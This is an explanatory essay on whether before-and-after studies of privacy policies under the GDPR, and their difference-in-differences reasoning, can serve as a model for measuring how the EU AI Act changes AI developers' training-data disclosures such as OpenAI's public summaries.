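# Can before-and-after studies of privacy policies under the GDPR serve as a model for measuring whether the EU AI Act changes what AI developers disclose?

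## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a law on the development and use of AI. Among other things, it requires the companies behind large AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Researchers who ask whether the Act changes what these companies tell the public are asking about cause and effect, and a similar question arose with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. After the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, research teams compared thousands of websites' privacy policies from before and after that date and found that many had changed. These studies are an obvious model for measuring the AI Act's effect, but how good a model they are depends on what they showed and on how closely AI companies' documents resemble privacy policies.

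One company's documents are enough to show the problem. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, described the training data for its GPT-4o model in about a page of the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a document mostly about safety testing. It said it had used public web data, standard machine-learning datasets, and material from partners such as the stock-photo agency Shutterstock. It presented the document as part of its commitment to safety, in line with voluntary promises it had made to the White House.

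OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is a seven-page form with boxes to tick and fields to fill in. OpenAI ticked the top size band for every type of data, which for text means more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). It named the web crawler that collects pages for training and gave the period of collection as roughly 2018 to December 2025. It also confirmed that it had trained the model on data from people's use of products such as ChatGPT and on text, images, audio and video generated by other AI models. OpenAI published no such form in 2024.

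OpenAI's *EU AI Act*, a help page for customers, says the company publishes the summaries "in accordance with our obligations under Article 53(1)(d)" of the Act. That explains why the form exists, but not how much more the public knows because of the law, since OpenAI might have released some of the same information anyway. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), a trade-news report from January, says that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had by then issued general descriptions of their training data under a new California law. The contrast with 2024 is also less one-sided than the page counts suggest, because OpenAI named Shutterstock in the older document and no data partner in the newer one.

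The timing of OpenAI's summaries is also odd. The duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025. That December, the think tank Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI and Google were still describing their training data much as they had for earlier models, and that Mistral, a French developer, had done little better. When GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened the training-data section of its system card with nearly the same sentence it had used for GPT-5 eight months earlier. The GPT-5.5 summary is dated 29 July 2026, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, although GPT-5.2 had been on the EU market since December 2025. Three days later, on 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to penalise companies that had not complied.

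Those dates may not show when each summary first appeared, because a company can revise a summary and re-date it. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), by a Dublin research group, had already graded a version of the GPT-5.5 summary from 26 June. Still, the sequence makes it at least plausible that the approach of enforcement influenced OpenAI more than the duty itself did, though one company's dates can't establish this.

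### The two laws

The GDPR governs what organisations may do with personal data (information about an identifiable person). The EU adopted it in April 2016 and gave organisations two years to prepare before it began to apply on 25 May 2018. It covers any company that offers a service in the EU, wherever the company is based (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018, *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*). EU law also counts IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet, as personal data, so practically every website with European visitors handles personal data and must tell those visitors so. Websites use their privacy policies to explain, in the plain language the GDPR requires, who is handling visitors' data, why, and on what legal basis, and what rights visitors have. The largest fines reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is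 higher. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2020) names the fines as one of the main differences between the GDPR and earlier privacy laws.

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. According to the European Commission's official outline, *AI Act*, these range from banned uses, such as social scoring, through high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, to systems with little or no risk. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Among other things, these rules require the provider, meaning whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market, to publish a summary of the model's training data using the Commission's template. The summary is meant to make training data more transparent and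 to help people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

The Act came into force in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) puts the first bans in February 2025, the rules on general-purpose models in August 2025 and the Act's general application in August 2026. In the summer of 2026, the EU amended the law to postpone most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028. For the training-data summary, the duty date, when the obligation starts to apply, was 2 August 2025 for new models. The enforcement date, when the regulator can start to punish breaches, was 2 August 2026.

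### Telling a law's effect from everything else

Suppose a town council votes in January that from 1 March every café must display a list of the allergens in its food. A resident had counted the lists in December, when 20 of the town's 100 cafés displayed one. In June she counts again and finds 70, a rise of 50. This is a before-and-after comparison, which measures how an outcome changed from before a date to after it, without comparing that change with the change in another group.

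The council's rule may not account for all 50. Suppose that in April a television programme about a fatal allergic reaction alarmed café owners across the country. Some of them would have put up a list even without the rule. The programme is a confounder, another cause that changes the outcome at the same time as the law, so that an observer can mistake its effect for the law's. To measure the rule's effect, the resident would need to know how many cafés would have had a list in June if the council had never voted. That number is called the counterfactual, and she can't count it because the council did vote.

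She can estimate it, though. The next town has no such rule, and its café owners watched the same programme. There the count went from 30 cafés out of 100 to 60. These cafés are her comparison group: the rule does not bind them, so they give some idea of what would have happened without it. If her own town would also have gained 30 lists, it would have gone from 20 to 50, and the rule accounts for the remaining 20:

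(70 − 20) − (60 − 30) = 50 − 30 = 20

This calculation is called difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among those whom the law binds. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two towns would have changed by the same amount if neither had had a rule. They need not start from the same level, and here they don't. Nobody can check the assumption directly, but the resident would have better grounds for believing it if she had counted for several years before the rule and seen both towns change by similar amounts.

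This is a natural experiment, meaning that an outside event changed conditions for some cafés and not for others, and no researcher chose which. In a real experiment, a researcher would draw lots to decide which cafés got the rule, so that the two groups differed only by chance. Here a council decided, perhaps because its residents already worried about allergies more than their neighbours did. In that case, its cafés might have produced more lists even without the rule.

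Even a good comparison group can give a wrong estimate if there is spillover, an effect of a law on those it does not bind. For example, a chain with branches in both towns may decide to print one list for all of them. If 10 of the 30 new lists next door appeared for that reason, the rule caused those too, and only the other 20 indicate what would have happened in her town without the rule. The rule's effect in her town is then 30 new lists, so her estimate of 20 is too low.

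Other errors come from when she counts and which cafés she includes. Some owners may have put up a list as soon as the council voted. Responding to a law before its duties apply is called anticipation. If she had first counted in February, she would have treated those cafés as if they had always had a list. Careless cafés may also close and be replaced by careful ones. This is called a composition change, and it raises the share of cafés with a list even though no owner has changed a habit.

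The units in the GDPR studies are websites. Degeling and colleagues followed popular sites in all 28 countries then in the EU through most of 2018, and about half of the sites with policies changed them in the last month before the law applied. That is mainly a before-and-after comparison. Linden and colleagues paired an old and a new version of each of more than 6,000 English-language policies, with one set from sites popular in EU countries and another from sites around the world. The second set is at least a possible comparison group. For the AI Act, the units would be AI developers or the documents they publish, and a comparison group would have to come from developers or documents the Act doesn't cover.

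### The argument for copying the GDPR studies

The case for using the GDPR studies as a model rests on five premises.

1. Websites changed their privacy policies around May 2018.
2. The GDPR caused that change.
3. The AI Act's duties leave a trace in public documents.
4. Researchers can compare those documents over time.
5. Researchers can separate the Act's effect from everything else that moved in the same period.

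If all five hold, a research team could collect what AI developers published before and after the Act's duties began, measure the difference, and attribute a specific share of the change to the law.

The two premises about 2018 need different evidence. Comparing an old and a new version of a privacy policy is enough to show that the text changed. Showing that the GDPR changed it also requires evidence about the counterfactual, meaning what the same website would have published in the summer of 2018 if the EU had never passed the law. Convincing evidence of that kind would give the AI Act researcher more than a historical precedent, because it would show that this kind of study can isolate the effect of a disclosure law.

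The premise that compliance leaves a public trace depends on how the law is designed. A company can meet some legal duties by sending a file to a regulator or keeping one internally, and a researcher who reads only public documents would see no sign of this compliance. OpenAI's summaries are the kind of public trace the argument requires.

To measure change over time, a researcher needs documents that can be compared with each other. A website usually has one privacy policy and replaces the text when something changes. Both GDPR teams could recover older versions from the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages. The equivalent for OpenAI would be to score a page about GPT-4o and a form about GPT-5.5 on the same scale. This assumes that the scores would be comparable, even though the two documents describe different models and OpenAI wrote them for different purposes.

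To separate the Act's effect from other causes, a researcher needs a comparison group that the Act doesn't cover. California's training-data law is one possible confounder. If it led OpenAI to prepare a description of its data in January 2026, the company might have made public some of what it published in Europe that summer even without any European law.

All five premises concern what companies publish, not how they build their systems, and either can change without the other. Degeling and colleagues found that many websites rewrote their privacy policies in 2018, while the average number of tracking services on their pages stayed about the same. In its summary for GPT-5.5, OpenAI states that its crawler is designed to respect robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. A study of documents could establish that OpenAI made this statement in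 July 2026, and perhaps that it did so because of the Act. Finding out whether the crawler obeys the file, or whether it behaved any differently before the Act, would require examining its visits to websites. A developer could also drop a dubious source of data because of the Act and never mention it in public.

The AI Act would still matter if it changed only what developers publish, because a photographer who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her pictures can act only on what she can find out. The Commission had people like her in mind when it described the summaries' purpose.

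## What changed in privacy policies around May 2018

The argument for copying the GDPR studies starts from the claim that websites changed their privacy policies around May 2018. This could mean that a site published a policy where it had none, edited the one it had, or told readers something it used to leave out. Degeling and colleagues have the best evidence on which sites had a policy and when they edited it, while Linden and colleagues looked much more closely at what the policies told readers.

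### Most sites already had a policy

Degeling and colleagues started with the 500 most visited websites in each of the 28 EU countries, as ranked by the web-traffic company Alexa. Many sites appeared on several national lists, which left 6,759 different sites. (The paper's abstract gives 6,579, but the counts in the body add up to 6,759.) The researchers scanned the sites 12 times between January and October 2018. They ran one scan in most months and three in May, two before the GDPR applied and one just after.

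An automated browser searched each homepage for links with phrases that usually lead to a privacy policy, in all 24 official EU languages. In January, after 25 May and in October, the researchers manually checked every site where the software had found no policy, and sometimes tried creating an account to find one. In January the software found 3,476 policies and the researchers found another 1,624, so a fully automatic study would have missed about a third of them.

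Among sites that stayed online, the share with a privacy policy rose 4.9 percentage points, from 79.6% in January to 84.5% just after 25 May. These figures count each site once. Averaging the 28 national lists in the paper's country table gives higher levels, about 84% and 89%, but about the same rise. *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020), a later project that assembled about a million policies, describes the change as a slight uptick, which seems fair.

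The rise was largest where policies had been least common. The share of sites with a policy went from 59.9% to 75.6% in Latvia and from 63.5% to 76.2% in Estonia, but only from 95.5% to 97.2% in the UK. It rose almost 10 percentage points among education sites and fewer than 4 among shopping sites, nearly all of which already had a policy. Of the 1,281 sites that Degeling and colleagues found without a policy in January, 350 had added one by the end of May and 931 had not, although the GDPR in effect required all of them to have one. Growth then nearly stopped, with the overall share rising only 0.9 points between June and November.

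The January and May figures cover the same sites. On average, only 387 of the 500 sites on a country's January list were still on its list in May. If the researchers had compared the full lists, the share could have risen just because the sites on them had changed.

### Half of the sites edited their policies in the last month

To find out when policies changed, Degeling and colleagues compared pairs of versions, dividing the number of sentences the two shared by the number of distinct sentences across both. Identical texts score 1. If a site keeps all 50 sentences of its old policy and adds 10 new ones, the score is 50/60, or about 0.83. For the period before their own scans, the researchers used copies from the Internet Archive.

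About half of the sites updated their policies in the month before 25 May 2018, and 72.6% of those with an existing policy did so between January and June. If sites had spread their updates evenly over the two years they had to prepare, about 4% would have updated each month. More than 60% made no changes in 2016 or 2017. In the month after the deadline, 118 sites changed their policies for the first time since early 2016.

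Hosseini, Utz and colleagues (2024), in *A Bilingual Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Policies*, reanalysed the same collection of policies and narrowed the jump to a single week. They took the sites that appeared in every scan, 479 with English policies and 138 with German ones, and divided the text into passages on separate subtopics. Between 18 and 25 May, the average English policy grew from 34 passages to 38, and the average German one from 23 to 40. Both averages then stayed near their new level or rose slightly through the end of the year. The English policies had been growing since December, when they averaged 29 passages, but the German ones had barely changed before the week of 18 May.

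The new text was at least partly about the GDPR. Degeling and colleagues translated important phrases from the law into every official EU language and searched the policies for them. The share of policies that mentioned "legitimate interest", a legal ground for processing personal data, rose from 7% in January to 19.2% in May. The share that mentioned the right to complain rose by 11 percentage points, and the share that mentioned a data protection officer rose by about 9. The average policy grew from 3,044 words in March to 3,603 in late May, though policies had already been getting longer for two years.

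A website can use these phrases and still tell visitors little. It can also comply without them, because the GDPR doesn't prescribe the wording. So the keyword counts are better evidence that the edits were about the new law than that visitors learned more.

Sites' handling of visitors' data changed much less. In January the average site used about 3.5 outside tracking services, and the researchers found no significant change by June. The number of cookies set by outside companies, about 5.4 per site, didn't change either. However, 146 sites stopped using advertising or tracking services, and 37, including those of the *Washington Post* and *Forbes*, waited for consent before tracking anyone. Far more sites added a cookie notice, and the share displaying one rose from 46.1% in January to 62.1% at the end of May.

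### Choosing a "before" and an "after"

To study what the policies covered, Linden and colleagues needed two versions of each policy that software could read. For their EU set, they took the 3,000 most popular sites in each member state, which came to 35,102 different sites. For their "global" set, they took the 1,000 most visited sites in each of 25 categories, such as business, the arts and regions of the world, which came to 22,114 sites. Europe was one of the regions, so the global set can include EU sites.

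A crawler visited every homepage and collected links with words such as "privacy" or "policy" in the address or title, which produced 24,529 candidate pages. A language detector then rejected pages that were not in English, and a small neural network estimated the probability that a page was a privacy policy. The researchers had trained the network on examples from a pool of 1,000 known policies and 1,000 other web pages, and it classified 99.09% of the held-back test pages correctly.

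That figure probably overstates how well the classifier worked in practice. The 1,000 other pages were chosen at random and had no privacy-related words in their addresses or titles, so they were easy to tell apart from policies. In practice, the classifier had to sort pages the crawler had picked because they had such words, and a page about cookies, for example, is harder to tell from a privacy policy than a news story is. Linden and colleagues reduced the risk of misclassified pages by checking a random sample of the texts by hand.

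The classifier accepted 8,595 pages across the two sets. For each page, the researchers requested at most one Internet Archive snapshot a month from January 2016 to May 2019. They removed menus and footers and compared the snapshots using Levenshtein distance, which counts how many characters must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. They treated a change as significant if the two snapshots were 95% similar or less. This threshold excludes corrected typos and new phone numbers, but in a long policy it also excludes a short new paragraph, however important.

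They then gave each policy a key-change date, the month closest to the GDPR's start in which the text changed significantly. The "before" version is the last stable one that precedes both the key-change date and May 2018. The "after" version is the most recent snapshot they could get.

An imaginary online shop fixes a few sentences of its privacy policy in February 2018, rewrites the policy in mid-May and rewrites it again in January 2019. The February edit leaves 98% of the text unchanged, so it doesn't count. If the archive first captures the May rewrite in June, the key-change date is June 2018. The "before" version is the snapshot from April 2018 and the "after" version is the one from May 2019, which includes the January rewrite. Choosing a stable "before" version keeps half-finished edits out of the comparison. But the "after" version can date from a year after the GDPR took effect,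 and the measured difference then includes everything the shop changed in that year.

The study excluded policies that lacked a usable snapshot from both before and after the date. That left 3,084 pairs in the EU set and 3,592 in the global set. Because 398 policies, such as Microsoft's, are in both sets, the study covers 6,278 different policies.

The dates of the changes alone support the finding about the deadline. More than 45% of the policies changed between March and July 2018, and the most common key-change date in both sets was June. Degeling and colleagues put the peak in the month before 25 May. The two results are compatible because, with one snapshot a month, an edit from late May often first appears in the June copy. About 20% of the EU pairs and 35% of the global pairs did not change.

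### How the researchers turned text into scores

Linden and colleagues had more than 12,000 documents, too many to read by hand, so they used Polisis, a program that two of them had helped to build. Polisis divides a policy into segments, each a few sentences on one subject, and labels them. Some labels give the broad topic, such as data security or sharing with third parties, and others give details, such as the type of data or the purpose. The program was trained to assign labels using OPP-115, a collection of 115 policies of American companies in which experts had marked about 23,000 statements on how the companies handle data.

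The researchers could then query the labels instead of the text. In their own example, Polisis labels the sentence "We might share location data with advertising companies" with the topic "third party", the data type "location" and the purpose "advertising". To check whether a policy gives any purpose for sharing data, the query keeps only the segments that have the topic "third party" and a purpose other than "unspecified". The policy scores 1 if at least one segment is left and 0 if there is none. A policy containing the example sentence scores 1. It would also score 1 if the sentence read "advertisers may receive your whereabouts", which a search for fixed keywords could miss.

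A query of this yes-or-no kind can measure coverage, meaning whether a document mentions a required topic at all. Specificity, meaning how precisely a document describes a topic that it mentions, needs a finer scale. For most of the specificity queries, the score is the share of relevant segments that are not vague:

specificity = 1 − (vague segments ÷ all relevant segments)

Suppose a policy has four segments about the types of data the company shares, and one of them doesn't name the type. It scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If the company keeps all four and adds two more that don't name the type, the score falls to 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The policy counts as less specific, even though it still contains all the information it did before. Linden and colleagues cite a real example of worse specificity, in which the Human Rights Campaign, an American advocacy group, added a passage saying that it might release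 information to comply with the law or during a reorganisation, without saying which information.

### What the policies told readers

The table gives the main results. The compliance percentages are averages across seven checks, and the specificity percentages are averages across eight queries, so a policy can improve on one check or query and get worse on another.

| | EU set | Global set |
|---|---|---|
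| Average length before | 1,936 words | 1,709 words |
| Average length after | 2,621 words | 2,140 words |
| Increase in length | 35% | 25% |
| Compliance checks: policies that improved | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Compliance checks: policies that worsened | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Specificity: policies that improved | 25.2% | 19.4% |
| Specificity: policies that worsened | 22.7% | 17.8% |

Policies became much longer, a change that is easy to measure, though word counts are safer to use than syllable counts. The paper's text puts the rise in syllables in EU policies at 50%, but its table gives averages of 3,534 before and 4,670 after, a rise of 32%. The table is more believable, because the number of words rose by 35%, and a 50% rise in syllables would mean that the average word had become about a tenth longer. The global syllable counts look odd too. They rose by 38%, well ahead of the number of words,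 and their spread more than doubled, so a few extreme documents may have pulled up the average.

The longer policies were not easier to read. The GDPR requires concise text in plain language, but the average sentence in the EU set was still about 50 words long, compared with 53 before. Linden and colleagues showed screenshots of old and new policies to 470 online participants and asked how they looked. For EU policies, the share who found the appearance attractive rose from 47.7% to 51.1%, and the share who found the presentation clean and simple rose by a similar amount. Both increases have p-values of about 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. But the researchers asked three such questions, and the correction they use elsewhere for multiple tests would lower the threshold to about 0.017. The results are therefore weak evidence that the policies looked better.

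Coverage improved mainly on topics that policies used to neglect. Nearly all policies already described what the site itself collected, so coverage of that topic had little room to grow. Policies in both sets became significantly more likely to cover how long a company keeps data, how it treats groups such as children or Europeans, and how people can see, correct or delete their data. In the EU set, contact details for privacy questions also became more common. The paper reports the biggest gain for data retention, with an "improvement" of 52% in the EU set and 31% in the global set. The text doesn't make clear whether these figures are relative increases or percentage points, so they are more useful for ranking the topics than for judging how far coverage rose.

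For the compliance checks, the researchers turned seven items from the UK privacy regulator's GDPR compliance checklist for organisations into yes-or-no queries. These included whether a policy gives a purpose for collecting data, whether it names the recipients, and whether it explains people's right to see what a company holds about them. The explanation of this right improved the most, with 19.5% of EU policies leaving it out before and including it afterwards. Some policies got worse. The subscription site OnlyFans had promised to notify users of important changes in how it handled their data, but its later policy did not. In the same period, the *New York Times* added a promise of at least 30 days' notice.

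The share of policies that improved exceeded the share that worsened by 4.8 points in the EU set and 3.5 in the global set. After the change, an average of 59.3% of EU policies passed each check. That is a modest result compared with the amount of rewriting, but the checks also miss some of what was new. Polisis's labels are older than the GDPR, and the researchers had to leave out checklist items that the labels could not express. A policy that added a full account of its legal grounds for using data might improve little on these seven checks, though the keyword search by Degeling and colleagues would have detected some of the difference.

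Linden and colleagues conclude that policies became more specific on the whole, but their numbers barely support this. Of the scores that changed in the EU set, about 53% went up and 47% went down. EU policies improved more often than they worsened on five of the eight queries, including how the company collects data and why. The three exceptions were what types of data a company collects, what types it shares, and who receives them. Visitors may therefore have learned little more about where their data went from the extra 700 words.

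Policies that added a topic were not always precise about it. Of those that improved their coverage of data retention, more than 58% were still not fully specific about it. Part of the apparent loss of specificity comes from the scoring rule, which penalises any vague addition, as with the policy that went from 0.75 to 0.5. We can't tell from the scores how many of the 22.7% removed information and how many only added something vague.

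### How much of this is measurement error

The text comparisons need little interpretation, but the results on content depend on Polisis classifying policies correctly. Linden and colleagues tested it on 15 policies from the OPP-115 collection that were not in its training data, each labelled by three experts. Polisis agreed with the experts almost as often as they agreed with each other. On coverage, two experts gave different answers to 7% of the queries on average, and Polisis and the experts differed on 10%. Disagreement was higher on the compliance checks, at 19% between experts and 21% between Polisis and the experts.

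Errors of this size affect counts of how many policies improved and how many got worse. Suppose a program is wrong 10% of the time, at random, and no website changes anything of substance. A policy that meets a check will seem to have got worse when the program classifies the old version correctly and the new one wrongly, which happens 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the time. It will seem to have improved equally often, when only the old version is misclassified. The same rates apply to policies that fail the check, so 9% of all policies would appear to improve and 9% to get worse.

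Actual errors are less random than this. Polisis labels identical text identically, and a disagreement with an expert isn't always a mistake. Still, a fair part of the 10.3% of EU policies that "worsened" and a similar part of the 15.1% that "improved" may be noise. The net gain of 4.8 points is more reliable because random errors in opposite directions cancel out. If anything, they would make the gain look slightly smaller than it was.

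The errors cancel out only if Polisis is equally accurate on old and new policies, and nobody tested that. The test policies came from the same pre-GDPR collection as the training material. If Polisis had trouble with the legal wording that companies adopted in 2018, it would have missed some of the improvement. If the new policies used clearer headings and more standard phrases, it might have recognised practices that it had missed in the old versions, where they were described in less familiar words. The specificity scores are even less reliable, because the researchers could not check them against the experts' work. The scores depend on the number of segments in a policy, and Polisis divides policies into different segments from the ones the experts used.

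Better tools exist now, but they haven't removed the problem. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same kind of labelling task and compared their answers with those of the OPP-115 experts. For statements about sharing data with third parties, 91.4% of the models' labels matched the experts', but the models found only 70.8% of what the experts had marked. For data that a company collects itself, the figures were 81.8% and 70.9%. This is about as close as human annotators come to each other, and the models needed no special training. A researcher could therefore repeat the exercise today with far less preparation, but would still have to check whether the model misses the same things in old and new documents.

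The choice of language also affects the results. Linden and colleagues studied only policies in English, even in their EU set. In Hosseini and colleagues' data, German policies grew by about three quarters in the week of the deadline and English ones by about an eighth. The German sample is small and German can't represent the EU's other 22 official languages, but an English-only study may well have understated how much European websites changed their policies. Hosseini and colleagues also found that German policies were more likely to cite articles of the GDPR by number, while English ones described the same rights in words. A query that works in one language may therefore miss the equivalent change in another.

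Finally, the archive has gaps. Degeling and colleagues could recover about 2,187 policies per month for the months before 2018, fewer than half the number they found on live sites in January. Their comparisons from 2016 to 2018 use 1,610 policies, while those for May 2018 use 6,195. Sites with a long archive record may not be typical of the rest. The researchers also found a significant jump in changes between November and December 2017, which they think came mostly from switching from archived copies to their own scans. A study that collects its "before" and "after" documents in different ways can therefore find a change where none occurred.

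These problems don't cast doubt on the finding that updates clustered at the deadline. Two teams found this in different samples, and Hosseini and colleagues could narrow the timing to a week. Detecting that a text has changed doesn't require a classifier, and the false jump in December came five months too early to explain the one in May. The first premise therefore holds if it means that a large share of websites rewrote their policies within weeks of 25 May 2018, mostly by adding text. It also holds for the wider coverage of topics such as data retention, though the amounts are less certain. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that policies became much more specific, because the net gain was about 2.5 points on a measure that no expert had checked.

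## How much of that change the GDPR caused

The second premise is that the GDPR caused the rewriting of privacy policies in May 2018. The law very likely contributed, but a researcher who wants to copy these studies needs to know whether they measured how much. Measuring that requires an estimate of how policies would have changed without the law. Degeling and colleagues followed only sites popular in the EU, so the obvious candidate for a comparison group is the global set of policies that Linden and colleagues collected.

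### A rough difference-in-differences

In this case the formula from the café example becomes:

effect = (EU after − EU before) − (global after − global before)

Linden and colleagues compared the two sets but never subtracted one change from the other. The subtraction here is our own calculation from the average lengths they published:

(2,621 − 1,936) − (2,140 − 1,709) = 685 − 431 = 254 words

By this estimate, the GDPR accounts for 254 of the 685 words added to the average EU policy, and the other 431 would have been added anyway. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 685 to the law.

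The result depends on whether we expect EU and global policies to grow by the same number of words or by the same percentage. The same percentage may be the more natural assumption, because EU policies were longer to begin with. If the average EU policy had grown by 25%, like the global one, it would have reached about 2,424 words. It grew by 35%, to 2,621 words, so the increase beyond the global trend was 197 words, or about 8%.

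Chance is a smaller worry. The margin of error on the 254 words would be about 145 either way even if the old and new lengths of a policy were unrelated, an assumption that makes the estimate about as imprecise as it could plausibly be. So the EU set very probably grew more than the global set.

The same subtraction for the compliance checks leaves a difference of 1.3 points, from a net gain of 4.8 points in the EU set and 3.5 in the global set. Subtracting these gains from the later scores shows that the two sets started almost level, with an average of about 54.5% of EU policies and 54.7% of global ones passing each check. But 1.3 points is very small compared with the error in the measure. If the software was slightly less accurate on the GDPR's new vocabulary, and EU sites used more of it, that alone could hide a real difference of this size.

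### The global set was not outside the law

These calculations use the global set to estimate what EU sites would have done without the GDPR. The estimate is imperfect because many of the world's most visited websites offer a service in the EU and so had to comply. The 398 policies in both sets make up 11% of the global set, and some of them, such as those of the *Times of Malta* and the Irish rugby team Munster, belong to organisations based in the EU. If the shared policies grew as much as the average EU policy, removing them from the global set would raise the estimated effect of the GDPR from 254 words to about 286. The global set also includes an uncounted number of other companies that had to comply but aren't in the EU set.

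The GDPR also had spillover effects on companies it didn't bind. An American firm with no European customers may have copied its new policy from a larger competitor, or bought a template that a lawyer had updated for the GDPR. Whether companies in the global set responded to the law because they had to or because others did, the law caused part of the 431-word rise, so subtracting the whole rise removes some of the law's own effect.

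Let s be the share of the global rise that the GDPR caused by either route. Only the rest indicates what would have happened anyway, so the formula becomes:

effect = 685 − (1 − s) × 431

| Share of the global rise due to the GDPR (s) | Effect on the length of EU policies | Effect on the net gain in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 254 words | 1.3 points |
| 0.5 | about 470 words | about 3 points |
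| 1 | 685 words | 4.8 points |

At s = 1, the comparison group provides no information about what would have happened without the GDPR, and the estimate equals the raw before-and-after change. The published averages are consistent with any value in between. The two sets of policies cannot determine s, because s depends on how much the GDPR changed policies outside the EU set, which is itself a causal question.

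### How fast policies were growing anyway

The subtraction also assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the GDPR, policies in the EU and global sets would have grown by the same amount. This would be easier to believe if the two sets had grown by similar amounts in the years before the GDPR. Linden and colleagues downloaded snapshots going back to January 2016, but they report averages for only one version before the change and one after it, so readers can't check the earlier growth from their figures.

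Other studies cover much longer periods and show how policies were changing before 2018, though they don't separate EU sites from the rest. In *Privacy Policies over Time*, the median policy grew from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019, a rise of 74% (the paper calls it a doubling). Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, collected more than 50,000 different policy texts from 1996 to 2021, mostly from heavily visited sites. Their average length was 1,146 words in 2000, 2,159 in March 2011 and 4,191 in March 2021. Belcheva, Ermakova and Fabian (2023), in *Understanding Website Privacy Policies*, reanalysed the million-policy collection and found that the average policy grew from about 30 sentences in 2001 to 60 in 2019. Policies got longer on both popular and obscure sites, and in every category of website the researchers examined.

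So a before-and-after comparison across almost any pair of years would have found longer policies, with or without a new law. But 2018 does stand out. *Privacy Policies over Time* and Belcheva and colleagues both report steeper growth from that year. Wagner found that the average sentence grew by about 0.2 words a year before the GDPR and by 0.7 words in the year it arrived. The jump in policy length between March and June 2018 was statistically clear in her data, but it was only 0.18 of a standard deviation because lengths vary so much from site to site.

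The long series also allow a second estimate of the counterfactual. Wagner's averages for 2000 and 2011 imply that policies grew by just under 6% a year between those dates, well before the EU adopted the GDPR. For most policies that changed, the two versions Linden and colleagues compared were probably a year or two apart. Growth at the earlier rate would have added about 115 words to the average EU policy in one year and 235 in two. The GDPR and anything else unusual about the period would then account for roughly 450 to 570 of the 685 added words.

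Policies in the global set also grew more than usual. Ordinary growth would have added 100 to 210 words, but the actual rise was 431, so at least half of it was beyond ordinary growth. If the GDPR caused most of that excess, s is well above zero and 254 words is too low an estimate.

This is only an extrapolation. Wagner's websites differ from those in the EU set, the mix of sites in her sample changed over the years, and growth might have sped up in the late 2010s for reasons unrelated to the GDPR. Still, an effect of around 500 words seems more believable than either end of the range in the table.

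### Comparing policies that mention the GDPR with those that don't

Several teams made another comparison, between policies with and without GDPR wording, which gives much larger numbers. In Wagner's study, policies that mentioned the GDPR at any point grew by an average of 928 words between March and June 2018, while the others grew by 159. In *Privacy Policies over Time*, policies from the first half of 2018 that contained a phrase typical of the GDPR were an average of 136 lines longer than their previous versions, and those without such a phrase were 15 lines longer. Belcheva and colleagues found that policies with GDPR wording were about twice as long as the rest.

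Subtracting 159 from 928 doesn't give the effect of the law, because mentioning the GDPR is part of the response to it. The comparison therefore sorts websites by the outcome it is supposed to explain. The resident in the café example would make the same mistake by comparing cafés that displayed a list "in accordance with the new rule" with all the others. The second group would include owners who ignored the rule and owners who followed it without naming it, and neither shows what would have happened without the rule.

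In the million-policy collection, at least three quarters of the policies without GDPR phrases had no net growth, so most of them had probably not been rewritten. Length also skews the comparison, because a longer policy has more places to mention any given law. The comparison is good evidence that the big additions of 2018 were about the GDPR, but it gives a poor estimate of how many words the law added.

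### Early movers and late updates

Companies had two years' notice of the GDPR, and any text they added early ended up in the "before" version. The measured change can therefore depend on the starting date. In Hosseini and colleagues' data, English policies gained four passages counting from a week before the deadline and nine counting from early December. The starting date made little difference for German policies, which gained 17 passages from the later date and 19 from the earlier one.

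An earlier starting date captures more of the preparation for the GDPR, but also more of the policies' ordinary growth. Linden and colleagues' rule for picking the "before" version can still miss some of the preparation. Suppose a company rewrote its policy for the GDPR in November 2017 and revised it heavily again in May 2018. The rule picks a version from after the November rewrite, so everything the company added in November counts as part of the "before" policy.

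Other companies seem to have waited. According to Wagner, about 20% of sites changed their policy in any given month from 2005 to 2017. The share dipped slightly in the second half of 2017, then passed 40% in mid-2018. She explains the dip by saying that companies knew the law was coming but didn't yet know what to write. If she is right, some routine edits that would have appeared in the autumn appeared in May instead, so the spike at the deadline makes the total change look larger than it was, whereas early preparation makes it look smaller. Comparing whole years instead of weeks reduces both errors but allows more time for other events to affect the results.

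### Other explanations for the spike

The best-known alternative explanation is the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In March 2018, two months before the GDPR deadline, newspapers reported that the British political consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The coverage drew public attention to privacy, and a company might well have decided to explain its data practices better to users even without the GDPR.

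Policies changed little in the weeks after the scandal broke in March. Scans by Hosseini and colleagues show that between 26 March and 18 May, the average English policy grew by two passages and the average German one by one. In the next seven days, they grew by four and 17 passages respectively. If the scandal had been the main cause, policies should have started changing soon after it broke, not in the last week of May, when so many German websites changed theirs.

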